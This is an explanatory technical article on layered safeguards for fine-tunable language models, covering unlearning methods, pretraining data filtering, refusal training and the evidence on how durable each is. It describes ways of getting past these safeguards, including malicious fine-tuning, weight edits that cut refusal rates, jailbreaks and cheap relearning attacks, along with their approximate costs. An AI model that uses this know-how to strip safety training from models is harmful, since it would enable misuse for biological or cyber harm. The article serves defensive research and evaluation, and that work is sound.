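# Layered safeguards for language models that others can fine-tune: unlearning, refusal training, tamper resistance and audits after release

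## The four safeguards and the two ways a model reaches other people

Layered safeguards for language models are combinations of measures meant to keep a model hard to misuse after someone other than its developer has changed it. A developer normally trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. But the model stores the effect of that training in the same numbers as everything else it has learned, so anyone who can change those numbers can change the protection. Many people can, because some developers publish their models for download and others let customers retrain a model on the developer's servers. No known safeguard survives every kind of retraining, so developers combine several, hoping that an attacker who gets past one will run into another.

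### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that each set the strength of one connection between units. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), computes long lists of intermediate values called activations, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Pretraining sets the values of a model's weights. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including any knowledge of pathogens.

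Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and the developer's own safety training is largely fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The attack ran for roughly 10,000 steps, which is heavy by the standards of the field. A step is one update of the weights after one batch of examples.

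Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B (4,096 by r) and A (r by 4,096), and the model then computes with W + BA instead of W. If r is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Researchers use adapters both to install safeguards and to attack them.

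### What each safeguard is for

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, even though it may well be able to answer them. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal) can still bring it out.

Unlearning is training that tries to remove or disable a finished model's knowledge of a chosen subject. It uses a forget set of examples that the model should lose and a retain set on which it should stay unchanged. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that even someone who successfully jailbreaks a model can extract little from it if it no longer has the dangerous knowledge. Data filtering has the same aim, but the developer removes documents on the subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it.

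A tamper-resistant objective changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the finished model keeps its other safeguards when someone else fine-tunes it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning. They started from what the attacker needs, which is a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A defence can therefore work either by stopping the harmful training from taking hold or by letting it succeed but ruining the model's general ability in the process.

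A post-release audit checks whether the safeguards survived in a fine-tuned version of the model. How much it protects people depends on what the auditor can do about a bad result. Ongoing audits will also wrongly flag some harmless models (false positives).

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

What a developer can do after release depends almost entirely on who holds the weights.

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer gets one chance to act, before release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b,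 an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take down a model's page, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and nobody has to install a corrected version. Users can also delete any filter that ships with the model to block dangerous prompts or answers.

The defender also has the disadvantage of moving first. As Zloczower and colleagues point out, a developer can't fix the problem by training the defence for longer, because the attacker picks a training budget after seeing the released weights.

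Hosted fine-tuning gives the developer much more control. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the result through the developer's interface without receiving the weights. Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example in February 2026. The developer can read the data, test the new version, and refuse to serve it.

| Safeguard | Open weights | Hosted fine-tuning |
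|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Yes, before pretraining | Yes, before pretraining |
| Unlearning | Yes, before release only | Yes, and again after a customer's training |
| Refusal training | Yes, before release only | Yes, and again after a customer's training |
| Tamper-resistant objective | Yes, but it must hold unaided | Yes, and the developer can also control the customer's training run |
| Screening the customer's training data | No | Yes |
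| Filters on prompts and answers | Only while the user keeps them | Yes |
| Post-release audit | Only of altered copies that someone finds | Yes, of every version, before the customer can use it |
| Withdrawing a bad version | No | Yes |

That does not make hosted fine-tuning safe. Several published fine-tuning attacks used this kind of service, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. They also note that hosted fine-tuning can be a stage on the way to open release, since it lets a developer watch what people try to do with a model while there is still time to change the plan.

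### Four threats

Benign fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, for example when a company adapts a model to its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models that relied on circuit breaking, a method that redirects the activations on harmful material so that the model can't continue usefully, quickly regained their biological knowledge, while models with filtered pretraining data did not. An attacker can exploit the same weakness without any dangerous data.

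Malicious fine-tuning is deliberate and can have two aims. One is to make the model comply with requests it used to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose already circulate. The other is to give the model harmful skills it never had. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a 2025 OpenAI study, uses the term "malicious fine-tuning" and describes the company's attempt to make its own gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. A test of refusals would reveal very little about an attack meant to add harmful skills.

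People can also edit the weights or activations without any training. They can prune connections, merge two models, steer the activations while the model runs, or compress the weights to fit the model on a smaller machine. Some of these edits are routine engineering, but all of them can damage safeguards. Most tests of tamper resistance cover only fine-tuning, so there is far less evidence about direct edits. Customers of a hosted service mostly can't make these edits because they never hold the weights.

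The last threat is that someone supplies the knowledge a model lacks without changing the model, either by putting it in the prompt or by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. This may add little risk, since, as O'Brien and colleagues remark, a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. A model that is ignorant of a subject may also be worse at finding and using documents about it, just as human novices search less well than experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

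To compare attacks, researchers state an attack budget, which covers the steps, data, computing time and skill that the attacker uses. They most often report the number of steps, which is probably the most misleading figure. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable data may be harder, though it is unclear how much that slows attackers down.

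### What the tests measure and what they miss

WMDP-Bio is the usual test of whether a model knows things that would help someone make a biological weapon. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from Li and colleagues that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so experts wrote proxy questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and removed any they judged sensitive. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

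That is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more dangerous facts. It isn't evidence about laboratory skill or the reasoning needed to combine facts into a plan, so a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A low score is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or merely inaccessible. The multiple-choice format is also weak. Guessing at random among the four options scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and their unfiltered model scored only about 50%. They therefore used two stricter versions. In one, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

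For harmfulness, most of the work uses StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, and a second language model grades the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0. The grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625, and a refusal scores 0.

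The requests are deliberately easy enough that someone with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. The six categories (illegal goods, non-violent crime, hate, disinformation, violence, sexual content) don't include biological weapons. So a high harmfulness score shows that a model no longer refuses, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help with something hard.

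The score also depends heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of jailbreak on 150 pairs of a request and a model. The score was 96% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when they used a grader model with StrongREJECT's instructions. They read 50 of the answers, all from one model, and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. Their grader was a different model from the one that Souly and colleagues had checked against human raters, so that check doesn't apply to it. Harmfulness scores from two studies with different graders can't safely be compared.

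The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, a 2023 model, 50 requests with no jailbreak. The StrongREJECT-style grader counted no successes with one answer per request, but counted a success on half of the requests with 100 answers each, though picking the worst of 100 answers also selects for the grader's mistakes.

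Researchers also measure general capability, because neither a safeguard nor an attack is much use if it ruins the model. MMLU, the older standard, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Leading models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions that have up to ten options each and require more reasoning. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions as too easy and found 350 wrong answers in the official key. Rewording the prompt changed scores by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 on MMLU-Pro.

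Neither test covers long tasks or conversation, and an average over many subjects can hide damage in the subject that matters. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr, another 2023 model, its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. Anyone judging an unlearned model should ask for scores in the harmless subjects closest to the forget set.

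### What it means for layers to add up

Engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. In the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, the layers are independent, so that when one fails the others still work. For language models, that independence is an assumption that needs testing. A single fine-tuning run might undo both refusal training and unlearning, which would be a common-cause failure, where one event defeats several safeguards at once.

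A test needs a fixed model, a list of attacks and a definition of success, for instance a harmfulness score above 0.5 with almost no loss on MMLU-Pro. Let C be the smallest attack budget at which any attack on the list succeeds. The layers add up in cost if

C(stack) > max{C(layer 1), …, C(layer n)}

that is, if the whole stack costs more to defeat than its best single layer does alone. The alternative is to fix the budget and count failures. The layers then add up if the stack fails less often than its most reliable layer. Audits need this second version, because an audit leaves the cost of an attack where it was and changes the chance that the result goes unnoticed.

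The important comparison is between the combined safeguards and the best single layer. Developers often compare a protected model with an unprotected one, but that only shows that at least one layer works, and the others may add nothing. O'Brien and colleagues made the stricter comparison by testing models with data filtering alone, circuit breaking alone, or both. The combination resisted attacks through the prompt and through the activations better than either layer did, and did about as well on the other tests. But every version failed when the attackers combined fine-tuning with passages that contained the answers, so combining two layers can help against one threat but not another.

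## Removing dangerous knowledge, after training or before it

A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, which is called unlearning, or filter it out of the training data beforehand. Unlearning takes little compute and works on any finished model, including one that somebody else trained, but it is easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid it. The effects of data filtering last longer, but only the organisation that runs the pretraining can do it, and fully correcting a bad filter requires training the model again.

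### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient difference, RMU and circuit breaking all train the model by minimising a sum of two terms, one computed on a forget set and the other on a retain set. They differ mainly in the forget-set term.

Gradient difference works on the model's predictions:

L = −N(forget) + α · N(retain)

N is the next-token loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pretraining makes N small. The minus sign on the forget-set term reverses this, so every step makes the dangerous text less probable (researchers call this gradient ascent). The second term keeps ordinary text probable, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

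The term −log p has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is one half, 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Training can therefore keep lowering L by pushing p towards zero long after the model has become useless on the subject, and the damage tends to spread to other subjects. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on models from 2023 and 2024. The gradient-difference model revealed little of the removed knowledge under their prompts, but it also scored lower than the original model on a short version of MMLU, so general damage may explain part of the apparent forgetting.

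RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations instead. Let h(x) be the activations at one chosen layer when the model in training reads a text x, and let h₀(x) be the activations of a frozen copy of the original. Then

L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term reaches zero when every forget-set text produces the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers with nothing to work on. The second reaches zero when retain-set text produces exactly the activations it used to. RMU therefore has a definite end point, which gradient difference lacks.

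RMU grew out of a method that Li and colleagues first published in 2024 as CUT. CUT's target was h₀(forget) + c·v, where v is a "novice" direction. They computed v by prompting the original model once as a novice in the subject and once as an expert, then subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. CUT lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. Yi-34B's score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and the model lost about four points on MMLU. CUT needed to update only three layers, which made it practical for a model of that size.

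The choice of retain set probably explains some of the collateral damage to virology and computer security. The researchers had collected a retain set of harmless biology papers, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because a retain set too close to the forget set retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. However, general Wikipedia text provides very little information for separating harmless virology from dangerous virology during training.

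Circuit breaking also moves activations, but it has no fixed destination for them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used a loss based on the angle between the new activations and the old ones:

L = a · max(0, cos(h(forget), h₀(forget))) + b · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖

The weights a and b balance the two terms. The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations were (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, −3), the products 12 and −12 cancel, so the cosine and the first term are both 0. The "max" stops training from pushing the cosine below 0. The aim is to leave no trace of the old direction for later layers to use.

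Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to stop many kinds of harmful answers. When they replaced its cosine loss with the RMU loss, training failed to converge in their set-up. They also kept examples of refusals in the retain set. Leaving these out made the model more robust but less capable. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to biology knowledge, training adapters at six of the model's layers.

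### Suppression can pass for removal

These losses depend only on the model's predictions or activations on forget-set text, so they don't measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A small change around one layer can satisfy them while the rest of the network keeps most of what it learned. A model with a low WMDP-Bio score may therefore still contain the facts.

Early tests suggested that unlearning did remove the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and they did only slightly better than guessing. The team also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on two prompts. The search extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one chip.

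Jang and colleagues then looked at the answers. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the right format (a single letter from A to D), and about 40% of those were correct. They scored the rest as guesses, at 25%, which lowers the total to roughly 30%. Much of the low score therefore came from output that was not an answer. RMU clearly had some effect, since the original model scored 66.5% and neither prompts nor probes brought the knowledge back. Another method, ELM, also scored about 30%, but a simple change to the prompt raised that to 57.3%, so most of what ELM had supposedly erased was still there.

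Prompts and probes can find only knowledge that is still accessible in the damaged model, but fine-tuning can repair the damage. Testers therefore use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how fast its score on the forgotten subject recovers. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the main criteria for judging an unlearning method, and cites many studies in which a few examples were enough to restore the knowledge.

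The clearest relearning test trains a model on text that doesn't contain the facts being tested. If the model's score on those facts still recovers, they must already have been in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues ran a test of this kind with Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models recovered, which shows that circuit breaking had only suppressed their knowledge of biology, whereas the filtered models had no such knowledge to recover.

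A tester can also fine-tune on the dangerous subject itself, but some of the improvement will then be new learning. To account for this, the tester can give the same training to a model that never learned the subject. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it had kept some of the knowledge. If the two improve at about the same rate, unlearning offers little more protection than never having learned the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They took a model of 1.03 billion weights, trained on data from which medical documents had been filtered, and applied RMU to it. They then measured how improbable the model found the correct answers to medical questions, with and without RMU, relative to an unfiltered model. The gap was 1.27 for filtering alone and 4.69 with RMU added, so RMU made the model look far more ignorant. But the model with RMU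 needed only 0.15 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model did, compared with 0.10 million without RMU.

These tests are better at proving suppression than removal. If a model quickly recovers the knowledge after training on unrelated text, the knowledge was only suppressed, but a failure to recover it may only mean that the tester chose a poor training recipe. Testers also need a model that was never taught the knowledge for comparison, and outside researchers rarely have one for a large commercial system. O'Brien and colleagues released theirs partly to make this comparison possible.

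### Filtering the data: Deep Ignorance

A pretraining set has hundreds of millions of documents, and running even a small neural network over all of them costs money. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered in two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. 91.58% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, decided which of the remaining documents to drop. This stage can keep an ordinary article that happens to use the word "pathogen" twice.

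They tried the stages in several combinations. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase, which used a richer mix of specialised text. The "weak" filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it dropped 4.96%. Building the classifier and running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation for training the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

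On the stricter multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 43.0%, and the filtered models scored 35.4% (strong filter) and 34.0% (weak filter). When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4% (strong) and 26.8% (weak), about the level of guessing. MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and stayed at 44.8% with the weak one. Without an attack, filtering was only about as good as circuit breaking, which lowered the multiple-choice score more and the separate-rating score less.

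Filtering pulled ahead of the post-training safeguards once the attacks began. The filtered models still resisted after the full attack of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues ran this attack four times and reported 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which may cover one run or all four. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover all four, and put one full run at close to ten chip-hours, or about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would still cost only about $170.

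Maiwald and colleagues also describe this attack as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the filter survived it. The attack cost fifty dollars, and the cost of one that defeats the filter is unknown. It may not be much higher, since extra training steps are so cheap. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP questions and training sets cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that a good attack set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. They add that nobody really knows how good the data has to be.

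The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods, rather than only keeping dangerous knowledge from it. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of pretraining. At best, this made later relearning slightly slower, and it often raised the model's score on questions about the dangerous material. They suspect that training on text that resembled biology helped the model guess the answers.

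Other developers have had mixed results with filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues note that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They can't say exactly why, because developers seldom publish how much they removed or how they did it.

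### Protein models recovered for under $80

The main evidence against relying on filtering comes from models trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary language. A protein language model, for example, learns to fill in hidden positions in sequences of amino acids. Scientists use such models for tasks like predicting which mutations a protein will tolerate. This could also help someone redesign a virus, so developers of open biological models commonly leave viral sequences out of the training data.

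Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked as intended, and it worked better on larger models. At 3 billion weights, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 (a perfect ranking scores 1), while performance on other proteins barely changed. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models had been strongest.

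Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, and all of them caught up with the unfiltered versions. The most expensive recovery, for gap-filling at 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovering mutation prediction took less time and money. Recovery was also most expensive for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses, which were the least worrying material. In the 650-million-weight models, performance on influenza A and most other human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first check, with less than a sixth of the computation. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the study in October 2026, it called filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

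This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two attacks differed in size. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the attack on the language models used about 13 × 10¹⁸ operations. Fully restoring gap-filling in the largest protein model, which is less than half as large, took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸. An attacker using as much compute as O'Brien and colleagues might therefore have fallen just short of full recovery on the protein model too. Mutation prediction, however, recovered after 5 to 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so attack size can't be the whole explanation.

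The data probably matters more. Anyone can download viral protein sequences, and the attackers trained on the same families that the filter had removed. The attack on the language models consisted of two passes of training on about 24,000 papers, followed by questions about particular facts. Learning the statistics of a family of sequences from a large sample is more direct than picking up scattered facts from papers. If this is right, filtering should resist these attacks best where good training data is scarce, and worst where the removed data is in a public database.

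Scale may help the defender a little. Recovering the filtered knowledge took more effort in larger protein models because filtering had left them further behind unfiltered models. Maiwald and colleagues think this effort might become a real obstacle in much larger models, but that is an extrapolation from a single architecture with one training run per model.

Studies of genome models, which process DNA sequences, have found similar results. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, such as when generalizing from one species to another in the same genus, and that simple probes could find useful signals even without fine-tuning. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also improved some risky abilities of Evo 2, an open genome model, by fine-tuning it on the viral genomes that its developers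 had excluded from training. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the result doesn't show how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning reversed.

### DETER: pushing the subject down during pretraining

A filter throws away the documents it catches. Glarou and Jaggi use some of them as negative examples. Their method, DETER, starts from ordinary filtering, which in their experiments removed the most medical documents until 20% of all tokens were gone. Pretraining then runs as usual on what is left, except that after every 50 steps the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents:

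θ ← θ + c · η · ∇N(forget)

Here θ is the weights, η is the current size of a training step, and ∇N is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The multiplier c makes the suppression step five times the size of a normal one in most models and three times in the largest. This simplified formula leaves out the optimiser, which adjusts each step using running averages of earlier ones.

Gradient ascent has worked poorly on finished models, so its success here is a little surprising. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between suppression steps keeps restoring the useful abilities those steps damage. In their smallest model, plain gradient ascent gave a better trade-off than the six other suppression losses they tested.

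With DETER, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model of 1.03 billion weights to the unfiltered model's loss on such text. That was about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone, while RMU required 0.15 million. In a model of 113 million weights, DETER required only 3 times as many tokens as filtering, so its advantage grew with model size. DETER made the model slightly worse on general text and noticeably worse in biology, the nearest subject it was meant to retain, though RMU did more damage there.

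One of their side experiments shows that low scores can mislead. It let the suppression steps and the ordinary steps share the optimiser's running averages. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on medical text by 10.99 instead of 0.47, apparently a huge improvement. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack, and the whole attack took about as much effort as before. Sharing the averages had also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

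The absolute budgets are tiny. By the same rough estimate of computation as before, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes one H100 less than a minute. Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here but survived 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mostly because the studies define a successful attack differently. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful once the model predicts medical prose as well as the unfiltered model does, and a model can get much of the way there by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to questions. The results on medical questions in *DETER* fit this explanation, since the suppressed model still answered them worse than the filtered one when the attack ended. However, it was no longer worse than a model trained with a finer filter, which hides individual medical words and phrases instead of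 whole documents.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Language, 6.9 billion weights | Protein, 3 billion weights | Language, 1.03 billion weights |
| Removed subject | Biology related to weapons | Viral proteins | Medicine |
| Test of recovery | Correct answers to questions | Filling gaps in viral sequences | Predicting medical text |
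| Tokens in the attack | 305 million | Roughly 1 billion | 0.10 million (filtering), 2.09 million (DETER) |
| Attack as a share of pretraining tokens | 0.06% | Roughly 0.3% | 0.0005% (filtering), 0.010% (DETER) |
| Outcome | Filter still held | Full recovery | Full recovery |

Because of these differences, the ratio between two methods in the same experiment is more reliable than a token count taken from a different experiment. DETER seems to improve on plain filtering, but nobody has yet tested it on a large model or a dangerous subject.

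### Which to choose

Filtering training data suits precise factual knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, such as laboratory methods for particular pathogens, but not general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a bad request, so removing examples doesn't remove the ability. Refusal training is the appropriate safeguard for such behavior. A filtered model can also still use dangerous material that a user supplies in the prompt, which circuit breaking can help prevent.

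Where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, both approaches also remove knowledge that legitimate users need, and attack tests don't measure that loss. Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues concede that unlearning such knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. In chemistry, they used their questions only to measure knowledge, because they weren't sure that the benefit of unlearning would outweigh the damage. Barez and colleagues add that a model may be able to reconstruct a removed procedure from harmless facts, and that removing those facts too would ruin the model for ordinary chemists. For subjects like these, it is usually better to control who gets the knowledge than to delete it for everyone. A developer who hosts a model can serve the unlearned version to the public and the original to vetted specialists. Some researchers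 are also working on ways to confine a subject to a small group of weights during pretraining, so that one run yields versions with and without it. A developer who releases open weights can't restrict access this way and has to decide whether the loss to legitimate users is acceptable.

A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model has no access to pretraining, so it can't filter the training data and can only use unlearning and circuit breaking. These methods are still useful on a hosted service, because customers can't modify the weights directly and the developer can apply the methods again after a customer's fine-tuning. In an open release, they will stop people who only write prompts and perhaps delay a casual attacker by an afternoon. Neither method should count as removal unless it has passed a relearning test on unrelated text.

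A developer that does control pretraining should normally filter for the few subjects where it fears the worst outcomes, since this adds less than 1% to the computation. The larger risk is a mistake in the filter. Casper and colleagues warn that a failure may show up only at the end of a long run, when the developer would have to start again. Small trial runs are the obvious precaution, though they may underestimate the filter's effect, which grew with model size in the protein models. It also makes sense to err towards removing too much of a narrow subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and to check whether the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences has suffered. If a developer discovers the danger only after training, unlearning can serve as a temporary measure until the next model, provided the developer has not released the weights.

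Finally, a developer should ask how easily an attacker could get the missing data. Viral protein data is free to download, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering in biological models as a way to slow or deter adversaries, not block them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the sequences. Controlling the sequences looks more attractive given their finding that a model that had not seen a viral family mostly failed to learn it from other families. Where the data is easy to find and nobody can restrict it, a developer who thinks the capability is too dangerous to release shouldn't expect a filter to make open release safe.

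## Training the model to refuse, and making refusal less fragile

Many harmful requests don't depend on a narrow body of facts that a developer could remove, so developers also train models to refuse.

### How developers train refusal

The training usually has two stages. In the supervised stage, the developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

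where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the refusal. This is the next-token loss from pretraining, counted only over the refusal. The developer also mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model that saw nothing but refusals would learn to refuse everything.

The preference stage compares two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses

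L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(r)/p₀(r)) − log(p(h)/p₀(h)) ] )

Here r is a refusal, h is a harmful answer, p₀ is the probability before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. When training starts, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling p(r) and halving p(h) raises the bracket to log 4 and lowers the loss to 0.22.

Both losses depend only on how probable particular answers are, so training can reduce them without removing any knowledge from the model. Suppose two models each get 100 requests for a dangerous procedure. Model A has learned the procedure but refuses every time. Model B never learned it and gives answers too vague to use. Both get a harmfulness score near 0. If someone then removes the refusals, Model A will give the procedure, while Model B's answers will be as vague as before.

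Real models behave like Model A. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 20.7%, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 47.5% to 46.8%. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the harmful compliance rate of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, from 5% to 97% without any training, though they counted a success if any of 96 altered versions complied.

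As the relearning tests showed, a model that seems to lack hazardous knowledge may still have it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tampered with a circuit-broken Llama 3 from 2024 and raised its WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 66%. The model had scored 70% before circuit breaking.

### Why refusal is easy to lose

Refusal training is fragile partly because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2's chat version, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the version without refusal training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", which cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

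Training has little reason to go deeper than this. People who write example refusals don't start by helping and then change their minds. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what would follow one. The probability of a harmful answer is

p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

and training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Anything that changes the opening, such as a jailbreak or an unlucky random sample, then exposes the second factor, which has hardly changed. Fine-tuning also changes the opening words fastest. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

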